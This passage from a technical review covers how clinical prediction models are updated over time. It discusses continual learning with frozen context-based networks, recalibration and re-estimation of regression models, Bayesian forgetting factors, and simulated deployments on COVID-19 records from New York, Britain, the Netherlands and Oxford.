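A more recent approach adapts a model without updating its weights. It uses prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which developers train in advance on a huge number of small datasets. A PFN predicts the label of a new case from a set of labelled examples, called the context. A hospital adapts the model by adding patients to the context.

Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, use this for continual learning in a system called Latent Concept PFN. An encoder first turns each input into a short list of numbers. During its initial training the developers steer those numbers towards findings that mean the same thing everywhere, such as an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. An existing network for tables, TabPFN, then makes the prediction from the encoded examples. After the initial training everything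 stays frozen, and only the memory $M$ changes:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\cup\tilde D_t$$

Here $\tilde D_t$ is a random sample of the new domain with a fixed number of examples per label. In the chest X-ray test, the system had to recognize tuberculosis at four hospitals in turn. It stored 16 images with the diagnosis and 16 without from each hospital, 128 in all. Forgetting was close to zero, although the best method that did update its weights was more accurate. Two of the four hospital datasets had also supplied images for the encoder's initial training, so those domains were not entirely new to it, although no image was used for both purposes.

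Freezing the weights prevents overwriting, but predictions for old cases can still get worse. In a test where new digits arrived in pairs, accuracy on 2s and 3s fell from 0.80 to 0.56 in one run after 6s and 7s were added to the context. Narayanan and colleagues traced most of the new errors to 2s that the system now misclassified as 7s. The encodings of those 2s had barely changed, but the stored 7s were too similar to them. The same kind of error could occur in a hospital if patients with a new disease resemble older patients who had a different outcome.

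The memory also grows with every domain, and once it is larger than the contexts the network was trained on, the system has to average its predictions over random subsets. Examples can become outdated, as when a patient from before an effective treatment was introduced stays in the context as evidence of a high risk that no longer exists. If the hospital has to delete a patient's record, the system loses that evidence, although removing an example from a context is easier than removing its influence from trained weights. Storing equal numbers of examples per label brings back the calibration problem of balanced replay. The share of images with tuberculosis ranged from 5.5% to 50% across the four hospitals, and a balanced memory does not preserve that difference.

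### Regressions and boosted trees

Many clinical prediction models are not neural networks, and the theory is different for them. The loss of a logistic regression normally has a single lowest point, so training ends there wherever it starts. If a hospital fine-tunes a regression on new patients until it stops improving, the result has the same weights as a new regression fitted to those patients alone and keeps nothing from the old model. A neural network's loss has many low points, and where training ends depends on where it starts, so fine-tuning may keep some of the old learning.

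A regression, by contrast, is easy to protect from overwriting. A model with 20 features has 21 weights including the intercept, and its full curvature matrix has only 231 distinct entries, so a hospital can store them all without the diagonal shortcut. For linear regression with squared errors, the loss is exactly a parabola, so the weights and matrix replace the old records completely. For logistic regression, they give an approximation that works well while the weights stay near their old values. The Bayesian updating that Jenkins and colleagues describe uses the same principle. But a regression has few spare weights, so when data from old and new patients conflict, no set of weights fits both groups well unless someone adds a feature that tells them apart.

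Gradient-boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. EWC, synaptic intelligence and GEM don't apply to them directly, because branching rules can't shift gradually as a network's weights do. A common update method keeps the old trees and adds new ones fitted to new patients. A hospital can restore the old model by removing the new trees, but while they are in use, predictions for earlier patients can still change. If a new tree adds 0.8 to the log-odds of everyone over 60, a 70-year-old with an unrelated illness and a predicted risk of 10% moves to 20%. Replay works for trees as it does for networks, because it only changes the training data. Distillation can work too if the software accepts probabilities as targets.

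### What each method has to keep

A hospital's choice of method depends heavily on what it has. With only the weights of a purchased network, it can recalibrate, fine-tune, distil the old predictions or add separate weights. To use EWC or synaptic intelligence, it also needs importance values from the developer, and to use generative replay, it needs a generator. These requirements may not be clear from a method's published name. For instance, King and colleagues compute EWC's importance values from a store of old patient records, so their version needs the same records as replay. The table lists what each method has to keep between updates, in addition to the current model unless otherwise noted.

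| Method | Old records | Summaries | Old weights | Growth with each new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | None | None | None |
| EWC | None, once the importance values exist | One importance value per weight | One reference copy | None with a single penalty |
| Synaptic intelligence | None | One importance value per weight | One reference copy | None |
| Learning without forgetting | None | Old predictions for the new patients, during the update | Previous model, during the update | None |
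| Plain replay | A sample from each domain | None | None | Grows, unless each domain gets a smaller share |
| GDumb | A balanced sample of fixed size | None | None | None |
| GEM | A sample from each domain | None | None | Grows, unless each domain gets a smaller share |
| Generative replay | None | A generator | Previous model, during the update | None, if the generator keeps its size |
| Separate weights | None | None | Those of every earlier domain | One more set of weights |
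| Frozen network with context | Labelled examples from each domain | None | None beyond the frozen network | Grows, unless someone removes examples |
| Full retraining | All | None | None | Grows with every record |

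## Simulated deployment on pandemic records: recalibrating and refitting simpler models

Most of the methods described so far come from research on neural networks. Statisticians had methods for updating regression models long before COVID-19, and several teams tested them on data from the pandemic. In these simulated deployments, the teams fed past patients' records to a model in date order, updated it with recent outcomes, and scored it on the patients who came next.

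### From one number to all of them

The statistical updates form a ladder, on which each rung re-estimates more of the model than the rung below. T-MACS, which emergency departments in Greater Manchester use to estimate the probability of a heart attack in patients with chest pain, is small enough to show the differences. It has an intercept and seven weights. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, give its log-odds as

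$$L = -4.766 + 1.713\,x_{\text{ECG}} + 2.058\,x_{\text{sweating}} + \dots$$

Here $x_{\text{ECG}}$ is 1 if the heart tracing shows signs of poor blood supply, and $x_{\text{sweating}}$ is 1 if staff see the patient sweating.

Intercept-only recalibration keeps the seven weights and adds one constant $a$, which a program estimates from recent patients:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + L$$

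Logistic recalibration also estimates a slope $b$:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + bL$$

With $b = 0.8$, the weight on sweating shrinks from 2.06 to 1.65 and the weight on the heart tracing from 1.71 to 1.37. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that a slope below 1 means the old weights are too large for the new patients.

In T-MACS, a patient whose only sign is sweating gets a higher risk than one whose only sign is an abnormal tracing. Recalibration with a positive slope cannot reverse that order. Re-estimation can, because it fits all eight numbers again and keeps only the old model's choice of features. There is also a halfway version. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, describe a method that first rescales all the weights and then corrects only those that clearly differ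 in the new data:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = b\,\beta_{\text{old}} + \gamma$$

Most entries of the correction $\gamma$ are zero. Extended re-estimation, the most extensive update method, also allows the choice of features to change. For T-MACS, Reynard and colleagues planned to consider predictors from two other chest-pain scores.

The more extensive updating methods apply to regression models. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, found no guidance on updating deep neural networks. Recalibration, however, works on any model that outputs a probability, and *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a test for whether it will be enough. The test sorts a model's errors into four kinds. Recalibration can correct errors in the intercept or the slope, and a more flexible curve can correct errors in the shape of the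 relationship between predicted and real risk. Errors tied to the patients' features themselves call for retraining or new information. The paper also warns that a team has to check the updated model on new patients, because the patients used for the update will no longer show the errors that the update fitted.

### How fast to forget

Bayesian updating also changes every weight, but it starts from the old ones. The old estimates $\hat\beta_{t-1}$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_{t-1}$, which records how uncertain they are, supply the prior for the next batch:

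$$\beta_t \sim N\!\left(\hat\beta_{t-1},\ \Sigma_{t-1}/\lambda\right)$$

The forgetting factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by it inflates the uncertainty of the old estimates, so the new data count for more. This is nearly the same calculation as elastic weight consolidation, with the full curvature matrix in place of the diagonal. In the earlier example with one weight, where the old patients favoured 1 with curvature 4 and the new ones favoured 3 with curvature 1, the update gives

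$$\theta = \frac{4\lambda\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3}{4\lambda + 1}$$

That is 1.40 with no forgetting, 1.43 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 1.67 at $\lambda = 0.5$.

One update at 0.9 therefore changes little, but the discount compounds, so after $k$ further updates a batch has $\lambda^k$ of its original weight. If all batches carry equal information, the total memory levels off at $1/(1-\lambda)$ batches, which is ten for 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99. A published forgetting factor is hard to interpret without the batch size, because a hundred batches is 25 years of data for a team that updates every quarter and a hundred patients for a team that updates after each patient.

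*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) cites advice to choose a forgetting factor between 0.99 and 1 for stable processes and to allow anything between 0.90 and 1 for volatile ones. In the paper's own simulations, anything from 0.50 to 0.99 performed about equally well. That may not hold in other set-ups, because the simulations ran only four updates and applied the factor only to the weights. The general level of risk had a vague prior, so its estimate came almost entirely from the newest data.

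Discounting older records also has no effect until new data arrive. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* gave older records less weight in models trained before the pandemic. Performance still fell, which the paper interprets as a sign that the change was sudden.

### Two years of admissions in New York

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest test of the ladder of updating methods on pandemic records. Its models predicted whether patients admitted with COVID-19 would be alive after 28 days. The data covered 34,912 patients from 12 hospitals of Northwell Health, a hospital group in the New York area. The team trained the models on 7,346 patients admitted to 11 of the hospitals between 2 March and 23 April 2020, and tested them on 1,889 patients admitted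 to the twelfth hospital in the same weeks. They used the other 25,677 patients, admitted up to 3 April 2022, for the simulated deployment.

The team compared three kinds of model, each with six predictors. One was the team's own survival calculator, NOCOS, which doctors and hospital managers had used during the pandemic. The others were a logistic regression and XGBoost, a program for building boosted decision trees. All three used age and blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, as predictors.

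Levy and colleagues simulated deployment by measuring calibration in the latest 2,000 patients, moving this window forward 500 patients at a time. Whenever the integrated calibration index (ICI) in the window rose above 0.03, they updated the model on the same 2,000 patients, then waited out the 28-day follow-up before applying the new version. They also ran the simulation without the wait, as if each patient's outcome were known on admission, which made updating look better than it could be in practice.

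Without updates, the calculator's ICI went from 0.047 in the first check to 0.119 over the following two years, while its AUROC only slipped from 0.772 to 0.758. The results for all three models over those two years were:

| Update | NOCOS: AUROC / ICI | Logistic regression: AUROC / ICI | XGBoost: AUROC / ICI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 / 0.119 | 0.759 / 0.116 | 0.762 / 0.109 |
| Intercept only | 0.753 / 0.021 | 0.754 / 0.017 | 0.759 / 0.015 |
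| Logistic recalibration | 0.755 / 0.016 | 0.756 / 0.015 | 0.759 / 0.016 |
| Re-estimation | 0.749 / 0.014 | 0.756 / 0.018 | 0.749 / 0.015 |
| Extended re-estimation | 0.758 / 0.019 | 0.746 / 0.016 | 0.736 / 0.017 |
| Bayesian | – | 0.758 / 0.024 | – |

Every update removed most of the calibration error, and changing a single number in the model did nearly as well as changing all of them. Levy and colleagues chose logistic recalibration for the two regression-type models and an intercept-only update for XGBoost, partly because these methods need fewer patients. Bayesian updating had the highest ICI of the updates, 0.024, possibly because it gave too much weight to earlier patients while survival was still improving.

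Extended re-estimation lowered XGBoost's AUROC from 0.762 to 0.736, the largest loss in the table. Its ICI was good at 0.017, so an alarm based only on the ICI, like the one used here, would not have detected the drop.

AUROC drops slightly after recalibration because the table pools predictions from two years. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order within one period, but a patient from the summer of 2020 and one from the winter of 2021 got their predictions under different intercepts, so their relative order can change.

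Better calibration made the models more useful for decisions. Levy and colleagues calculated net benefit, which adds a point for each patient a model correctly flags as likely to die and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. At a risk threshold of 20%, the penalty is a quarter of a point. Over a wide range of thresholds, the unchanged models had a negative net benefit, so a hospital would have done better to flag nobody. The updated models had a mostly positive net benefit.

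One weakness is that the team chose the window size and the 0.03 threshold by running the simulation on data up to November 2021, which covers most of the period they then reported on. The fall from 0.119 to about 0.02 is much too large for this to explain, but the differences of a few thousandths between one update and another could easily come out differently elsewhere. A single hospital would also need far longer to fill the window. At the average rate of admissions, these 12 hospitals together took about eight weeks to collect 2,000 patients, about 220 of whom died.

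### What the intercept does

Survival in these records rose from 77.0% in the development and first validation data to 89.1% afterwards. In odds, that is a rise from 3.35 to 8.17, or on the log scale

$$a = \log\frac{0.891}{0.109} - \log\frac{0.770}{0.230} \approx 0.89$$

Adding 0.89 to every patient's log-odds multiplies the odds of survival by 2.44. For a patient with a predicted survival of 80%, the odds rise from 4 to 9.8, which corresponds to a survival probability of about 91%. A doctor using the old model would have seen a 20% risk of death when the correct figure was roughly 9%.

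This assumes an unchanged mix of patients, but the median age rose from 65 to 67 and the share of women from 40% to 47%. Actual intercept recalibration allows for such changes in the predictors because it compares outcomes with each patient's prediction, so its value of $a$ can differ from 0.89.

Still, the illustration is probably close to what happened. If a model keeps predicting 77% survival on average while 89.1% of patients survive, the average gap alone is 0.121, close to the unchanged calculator's ICI of 0.119. Levy and colleagues also found that the weights of the recalibrated logistic regression stayed reasonably close to those of the Bayesian version, which could adjust each weight separately. If the disease had changed which patients were at risk, the two sets of weights should have diverged.

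Sabzevari, Marateb and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics*, saw a similar pattern when they moved a model between countries. They trained it on 1,622 patients at one Barcelona hospital to predict death within 45 days. Among 170 Mexican patients, its most flexible version ranked patients well by risk (AUROC 0.935) but predicted 17.8% mortality when only 6.5% died. This is weak evidence because only 11 of the 170 died. The Mexican records also listed each patient's lowest oxygen level instead of the level at admission, which may have raised the predictions.

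Much of the drift in New York was a change in the outcome rate, and most of that change came early. Survival, calculated from the patient counts, was 77.0% in roughly the first seven weeks, 87.9% from then until mid-June 2021, 90.3% while the delta variant dominated and 91.5% under omicron. A hospital that had adjusted its model's intercept once, in the summer of 2020, would have corrected a large part of the error.

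### The price of re-estimating too much

XGBoost's loss of AUROC has a parallel outside the pandemic. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) predicted death within a year of a lung transplant and updated the model every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Quarters averaged 456 patients and 60 deaths, so refitting the model's 15 parameters left about four deaths per parameter.

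The unchanged model had an AUROC of 0.603. Intercept recalibration gave 0.605, and refitting on the newest quarter gave 0.570. The refitted model's calibration slope was 0.021, compared with 0.758 after intercept recalibration. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope of 0.021 means that almost none of the spread in predicted risk corresponded to real differences between patients. When the team added the seven previous quarters to each update, the refitted model's AUROC rose to 0.602 and its slope to 0.761. The recalibrated model's results hardly changed, because recalibration needs little data.

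Each refit on new patients alone discarded what the lung-transplant model had learned from 2,853 earlier patients, and the new quarter had too few patients to make up for the loss. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found the same problem with even smaller samples. Refitting on 250 labelled responses lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04 in each of four survey years. The typical sample contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts, and a hospital in the first weeks of an outbreak may have just as few deaths to use for refitting.

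### A million people and a risk that came in waves

Recalibration did much worse when the outcome rate rose and fell. Tanner and colleagues took records of one million adults from QResearch, a database of British general practices, and predicted who would die of COVID-19 within 70 days. These people were mostly healthy at the start, so the model had to predict both the infection and the death. The model was a simplified relative of QCOVID, which British authorities used to help decide whom to vaccinate first.

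The team used a Cox model, the standard regression for the time until an event. It gives a person with features $x$ the survival probability

$$S(t\mid x) = \exp\!\left(-H_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}\right)$$

The baseline hazard $H_0(t)$ sets the general level of risk up to time $t$ and serves as the model's intercept. Recalibration re-estimates it and keeps the weights $\beta$ fixed. For example, halving $H_0(t)$ raises a predicted survival probability of 80% to 89%.

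Tanner and colleagues trained the first model on data up to the end of April 2020. They then updated it on each three-month period and tested it on the next. Refitting and Bayesian updating could also use a new predictor, the number of recent cases in the person's region, but intercept recalibration cannot add predictors. The table shows the calibration intercept, which is 0 when the model predicts the right number of deaths, positive when it predicts too few and negative when it predicts too many.

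| Updated on | Tested on | No update | Intercept only | Refitting | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2020 | Aug–Oct 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Aug–Oct 2020 | Nov 2020–Jan 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Nov 2020–Jan 2021 | Feb–April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The scale is logarithmic, so the 3.16 in the middle row means roughly 24 times as many people died as the recalibrated model predicted. This happened because the original model had predicted about eight times as many deaths as occurred between August and October (top row). Recalibrating to those quiet months cut everyone's predicted risk by about that factor, just before the second wave. In that wave, the original model, which dated from the first wave, was too low by a factor of less than two.

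Refitting and Bayesian updating predicted the number of deaths in the second wave almost exactly, probably because they could use the regional case numbers. In the following period, however, they predicted about three times as many deaths as occurred, and the unchanged model came closest. No strategy was best overall, and comparing how well the models ranked patients by risk did not identify a clear winner either. In the second wave, the unchanged model had a C-index (an extension of the AUROC to survival times) of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for Bayesian updating and 0.91 for refitting.

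The New York models avoided this problem because they covered only people already in hospital with COVID-19, whose survival mostly improved from one period to the next, so an intercept that lags by two or three months is only slightly out of date. But the risk of catching the virus and dying of it rises and falls with the number of infections, so a lagging intercept can shift predictions in the wrong direction. Tanner and colleagues suspect that a model for people who have already tested positive would be less affected by these cycles.

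After the first Bayesian update, the C-index was only 0.76, against 0.92 for the unchanged model. The team had taken the weights from a Cox model, which lets the baseline hazard take any shape, and put them into a Bayesian model that assumed a constant hazard. A hospital that buys a model without its training data could easily make the same mistake. Each Bayesian update also took 12 to 24 hours to compute.

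### New treatments in simulated patients

The same team also simulated 600 datasets for each scenario, so they knew how the data were generated. When nothing changed over time, updating made calibration slightly worse than leaving the model alone, because each update added noise. When the yearly event rate fell from 5% to 2%, every method kept calibration close to correct, and updating each quarter worked better than updating once.

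The methods performed differently after a new treatment arrived. In the scenario with new patients every month, the unchanged model's final calibration intercept was between −0.58 and −1.18, meaning it predicted up to three times too many events. Quarterly recalibration brought the intercept to about −0.3, because it could correct the average prediction but not distinguish treated patients from untreated ones. Refitting and Bayesian updating accounted for this difference and kept the intercept within 0.02 of zero.

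In another scenario, the treatment also went to patients with a particular illness, who made up 5% of the population. Refitting often failed because too few patients had each combination of illness, treatment and outcome. In the first quarter after the treatment arrived, refitting was possible in only 5% of the datasets with monthly new patients. When it failed, the team kept the previous model. Bayesian updating still worked because its prior compensated for the sparse data, and it had the best calibration and C-index.

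These simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because Tanner and colleagues generated the survival times from the same constant-hazard formula that their Bayesian model assumes. Real hazards aren't constant, as the first QResearch update showed. But the argument for using a prior when data are scarce doesn't depend on that formula, and it is consistent with the lung-transplant results, where the refitted model did poorly until earlier patients were added.

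### When retraining improved the ranking

In the largest comparison, retraining did improve discrimination. *Clinically Guided Adaptive Machine Learning Update Strategies for Predicting Severe COVID-19 Outcomes* (Ayvaci, Jacobi and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1.11 million US patients to train XGBoost models that predicted, at diagnosis, who would become severely ill. It compared three strategies between March 2020 and November 2021. The average AUROC was 0.77 for a model that never changed, 0.81 with periodic retraining, and 0.80 with retraining prompted by clinical developments.

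The predictors explain much of the difference from New York. Early in the pandemic, patients' other illnesses and vital signs provided most of the predictive information. Later, geography, demographics and immunity from vaccination or earlier infection became more important. A model from March 2020 could not include the effect of vaccination because no vaccine was available yet, and recalibration cannot add it. The six New York predictors, by contrast, mostly measured how ill a patient already was on admission, and did not include immunity.

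Periodic retraining scored only 0.01 higher on average than retraining on clinical judgement. The averages from the 1.11 million patients measure only ranking, so they don't show which strategy gave the most accurate probabilities. Ayvaci and colleagues argue that retraining on clinical judgement is more cost-effective, but the savings depend on how often each strategy retrains, and someone has to recognise the important developments in time. Another option is to update when a statistical test detects a shift in the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that this worked better during the pandemic than updating at fixed intervals.

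A Dutch study comes closest to the needs of a hospital trying to predict which inpatients will soon get worse. In *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2022) predicted admission to intensive care or unexpected death within 24 hours, using data from 3,514 admissions to six hospitals. They trained one version of their random forest on patients admitted before August 2020 and then left it unchanged. They updated the other version every month for each hospital, retraining it on all earlier patients from the other five and then recalibrating it on the hospital's own earlier patients.

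Smit and colleagues measured discrimination by a partial AUROC that leaves out thresholds with too many false alarms. The updated model scored 0.82 and the fixed one 0.81, a difference well within the margin of error. The National Early Warning Score, a standard bedside score, scored 0.72. Building a model for COVID-19 patients therefore improved discrimination far more than updating it did. The monthly updates mainly improved calibration, though at one hospital the updated model still predicted too many deteriorations. Smit and colleagues suspect the cause was that hospital's cautious policy on admitting patients to intensive care, since the model in effect predicts a decision by doctors as well as the course of the disease.

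This design kept every earlier patient in the training data, so it is full retraining plus a local recalibration. It gives a hospital a reason to keep its records, but it cannot show how well a model performs when earlier records are unavailable.

### Patients from earlier waves

The teams in New York, Britain and the Netherlands scored each updated model only on patients who came later. They therefore did not test directly for catastrophic forgetting, which requires scoring the updated model on patients from earlier waves.

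One can calculate how recalibration affects predictions for first-wave patients without running an experiment. Only calibration gets worse. For example, the New York model with 0.89 added would predict 91% survival for a first-wave patient for whom 80% was right. If the first wave's conditions came back, the hospital could subtract 0.89 to restore its old model. It only has to keep one number per period, or two if it also adjusts the slope.

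Re-estimation offers no such shortcut, and a good score on the next batch is little evidence that the model would still predict well for earlier patients. A hospital can easily save the old weights of a small regression, but it must still recognize when to restore them. In the British second wave, conditions partly returned to those of the spring, and the model left unchanged since then predicted the number of deaths far better than the recalibrated model and ranked people by risk better than the refitted one. This is only indirect evidence of forgetting, because overfitting to the few summer deaths could have produced the same gap in ranking.

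Feng and colleagues recommend using past records to simulate an updating procedure and assess its risk of forgetting before a hospital adopts it. The New York data would allow this with little extra work, since researchers could also test each version of a model on patients from every earlier period. The first to check would be XGBoost with extended re-estimation, because it had already become worse at ranking the patients who came next.

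## Simulated deployment on pandemic records: updating neural networks

Thakur, Wang and colleagues at the University of Oxford posted *Mode Connections for Clinical Incremental Learning* in May 2023. They took a neural network trained on patients from 2019 and updated it on two sets of COVID-19 patients in turn. After each update, they tested it on patients from all three periods.

### What two updates did to a model from 2019

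The network predicts whether a hospital inpatient will need a higher level of oxygen support, or an unplanned move to intensive care, within 24 hours. It has about 96,000 weights and uses 77 features, including age, vital signs, blood tests and the oxygen the patient already receives. Each record describes one moment of a stay, so a single patient can contribute dozens of records.

| Dataset | Who is in it | Patients | Records | Deterioration events |
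|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | General inpatients | 70,919 | 1,988,742 | 23,203 |
| First wave, March–July 2020 | Confirmed COVID-19 only | 485 | 17,756 | 141 |
| Later waves, August 2020–June 2021 | Confirmed COVID-19 only | 1,730 | 59,956 | 460 |

Thakur and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with GDumb and GEM, which each relied on a store of 5,000 old records, and with their own new method, based on "low-loss paths". The table gives the AUROC on each group of test patients.

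| Method | Updated on | 2019 | First wave | Later waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | – | 0.886 | 0.611 | 0.613 |
| Fine-tuning | First wave | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.892 |
| GDumb | First wave | 0.868 | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| GEM | First wave | 0.849 | 0.883 | 0.889 |
| Low-loss path | First wave | 0.886 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| Fine-tuning | First, then later waves | 0.789 | 0.886 | 0.916 |
| GDumb | First, then later waves | 0.854 | 0.882 | 0.908 |
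| GEM | First, then later waves | 0.839 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| Low-loss path | First, then later waves | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.911 |

The 2019 model ranked COVID-19 patients only a little better than guessing. Part of the reason may be that everyone in the test set had COVID-19. Among general inpatients, a model can score well by separating people with lung disease from people with a broken hip. But this difference in patients can't explain most of the drop, because the model reached an AUROC of 0.887 with the same 77 features after one update.

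That first update, on first-wave patients, produced most of the improvement on later waves. It raised the score on those waves to 0.892 before the network had trained on any patients from them, and the second update added only 0.024. The score on 2019 patients fell by 0.050 after the first update and by another 0.047 after the second. The second update barely changed the score on first-wave patients (0.887 to 0.886), so the network's performance declined mainly on the general inpatients.

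Backward transfer, the average change in score on earlier domains, was −0.049 for fine-tuning, about −0.025 for GEM and −0.017 for GDumb. GEM and GDumb therefore lost less performance on earlier domains, and after both updates they scored only 0.007 to 0.008 below fine-tuning on the newest patients.

Differences that small can't be distinguished from chance in these data. Each test set was 20% of its dataset, which for the first wave is about 28 events. For an AUROC near 0.9, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.08 in the first wave and ±0.04 in the later waves. The real margins are wider, because the formula treats records from the same patient as independent. The paper reports much smaller uncertainties, 0.001 to 0.004, which presumably reflect variation between repeated training runs and not the chance selection of test patients. The results therefore can't be used to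 rank the four methods on COVID-19 patients. They are good evidence of forgetting, however, because the 2019 test set has about 4,600 events and a margin of less than ±0.01.

The comparison leaves out full retraining, although the team had all the records, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods performs better than retraining on all the data. It also leaves out calibration, which GDumb probably distorted because half of the cases it stored were deteriorations.

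Evidence from outside the pandemic suggests that a small sample of past records can be enough to update a model. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to predict weeks of dangerously high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. They retrained one model on a random sample of all past records, no bigger than an average batch. It ranked patients about as well as a model retrained on all the records, and both did better than a model retrained on only the newest batch.

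### A path from the old weights to new ones

The low-loss path appears clearly best on 2019 patients, scoring 0.884 after two updates, down from 0.886 originally. Thakur and colleagues state that the method does not suffer from catastrophic forgetting, but whether that description is fair depends on how the method works.

Earlier research found that a curved path of low loss often connects two good settings of a network's weights. The Oxford method looks for such a path with only one good end. It starts at the deployed weights $\theta_A$ and ends at a random point $\theta_R$, and a third set of weights $\theta$ determines how the path bends between them. The path is a Bezier curve:

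$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,\theta_R, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The formula gives the deployed weights at $t = 0$ and the random ones at $t = 1$. The program keeps both endpoints fixed and trains only $\theta$. It measures the loss on new patients at various positions $t$ and adjusts $\theta$ to bend the curve towards weights where that loss is low. This takes about as much computing as training one ordinary network. The program then evaluates points along the trained curve on the new domain's validation patients and picks the one with the lowest loss, $\theta_B = \phi(t_B)$. For the next domain, it repeats the procedure from $\theta_B$.

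In the example with one weight from the theory section, the deployed value was 1 and the new patients favoured 3. Suppose the random end is 0. Training over the whole curve then puts $\theta$ at 6.75, and the curve passes through 3 at about $t = 0.23$:

$$0.77^2\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 0.23\cdot 0.77\cdot 6.75 + 0.23^2\cdot 0 \approx 3$$

The program picks a weight of 3 because it has the lowest loss on the new patients. Fine-tuning also ends at 3. This weight has a loss of 8 on old patients, so the path itself did not preserve the model's performance on them.

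The method prevents forgetting because the hospital keeps the old weights, $\theta_A$, alongside the new ones and sends each patient to the network for the matching domain. The score of 0.886 on 2019 patients after the first update is therefore the 2019 model's own score. Thakur and colleagues expect the new weights to lie close to the old ones, since the task is the same, but they don't report how the new weights alone perform on 2019 patients. Without that figure, the method is best grouped with those that keep separate weights for each domain, and "no forgetting" holds only if the hospital sends each patient to the right network.

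The paper's appendix proposes a way to choose the network. For each domain $d$ and each outcome $c$, the program takes some training records, runs them through that domain's network up to the last hidden layer, and averages the results into a typical profile $E^d_c$. It passes a new patient $x$ through every network in the same way and picks the domain with the closest profile:

$$d^* = \arg\min_{d}\ \min_{c}\ \lVert E^d_c - f_d(x)\rVert^2$$

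One weakness is that these distances come from different networks, which may not share a scale. A network whose internal values are generally small will produce small distances for everyone, so it will be chosen for some patients who belong elsewhere. The paper does not report how often the wrong network is chosen. If every record reached its own network, scores on earlier domains would not change, but they fell from 0.886 to 0.884 for 2019 patients and from 0.902 to 0.891 for the first wave. Some of this could be variation between training runs, but it would also be expected if some first-wave patients went to the network for the later waves.

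A hospital could do the same job more simply by using the result of the virus test that separates the 2019 patients from the pandemic patients in this study. If it kept the 2019 network for patients without COVID-19 and used the fine-tuned one for patients with it, the scores in the table would be 0.886, 0.886 and 0.916. The low-loss path reached 0.884, 0.891 and 0.911, which is no better given the margins of error. Choosing a network automatically is more useful when no test exists yet or results take days, but the study has no patients in either situation. The team removed records from December 2019 to February 2020 because they might include undiagnosed cases.

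### Pretraining on patients from before the pandemic

A network's old weights can be useful even when it no longer has to make predictions for the old patients. In *RapiD AI*, Youssef, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used data from the same Oxford hospitals to recreate the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. They pretrained networks on general inpatients from 2016 to 2019. Each week they fine-tuned the networks on all COVID-19 records collected so far and tested them on patients from the later waves.

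In the first week, pretraining raised the AUROC of a standard network by 0.417. Judging by the percentages in the paper, it rose from about 0.38 to 0.79, so the network without pretraining did worse than guessing after one week of data. The first gain was therefore large mainly because the comparison network was so weak. Over the next 19 weeks, the average gain was 0.039. Pretraining raised the AUROC of TabNet, a more elaborate network for tables, by an average of 0.092 over all 20 weeks.

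XGBoost is a stronger baseline because it often outperforms neural networks on tabular data. In the first four weeks, the pretrained network's AUROC was 0.036 higher than that of an XGBoost model trained only on COVID-19 patients. Over ten months, it was 0.042 higher on average. Youssef and colleagues also found XGBoost erratic with so little data. With records from the first three months, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 depending on its settings. But this XGBoost model wasn't trained on the earlier patients used to pretrain the network, so the comparison mixes the effect of the extra records with that of the model type. Training XGBoost on both groups of patients would have separated the two effects.

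The paper multiplies the average gain by the number of COVID-19 admissions to estimate as many as 1,399 additional correct classifications a week across the British health service. This calculation is invalid because the number of correct classifications also depends on the threshold and on how many patients deteriorate.

Together with the earlier results, the pretraining experiment shows that a network that is nearly useless for predicting a new disease can still be a good starting point for training. The 2019 model scored only 0.61 on COVID-19 patients, but a week of new records made a similar pretrained network fairly accurate. Its weights already encoded combinations of vital signs and blood results that matter for breathing, and fine-tuning had to change how the network used them. A hospital that only needs a starting point has no reason to preserve the network's performance on the old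 data afterwards.

### Rejecting harmful updates

All these experiments treated the new labels as correct. In practice, staff make errors in diagnoses, codes and measurements, and a hospital that updates its model every few weeks may not have time to check them. In *Self-Aware SGD*, published in March 2023, Thakur and colleagues tried to filter out the effects of these errors automatically. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure.

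The filter starts by summing up the model's whole history in one direction. If $\theta_0$ is the random starting point of the original training and $\theta_1$ the deployed weights, the historical gradient is $g_h = \theta_0 - \theta_1$. For each new batch the program computes the gradient $g$ and reduces it to two numbers, its length and its cosine similarity to the historical one:

$$C = \frac{g\cdot g_h}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_h\rVert}$$

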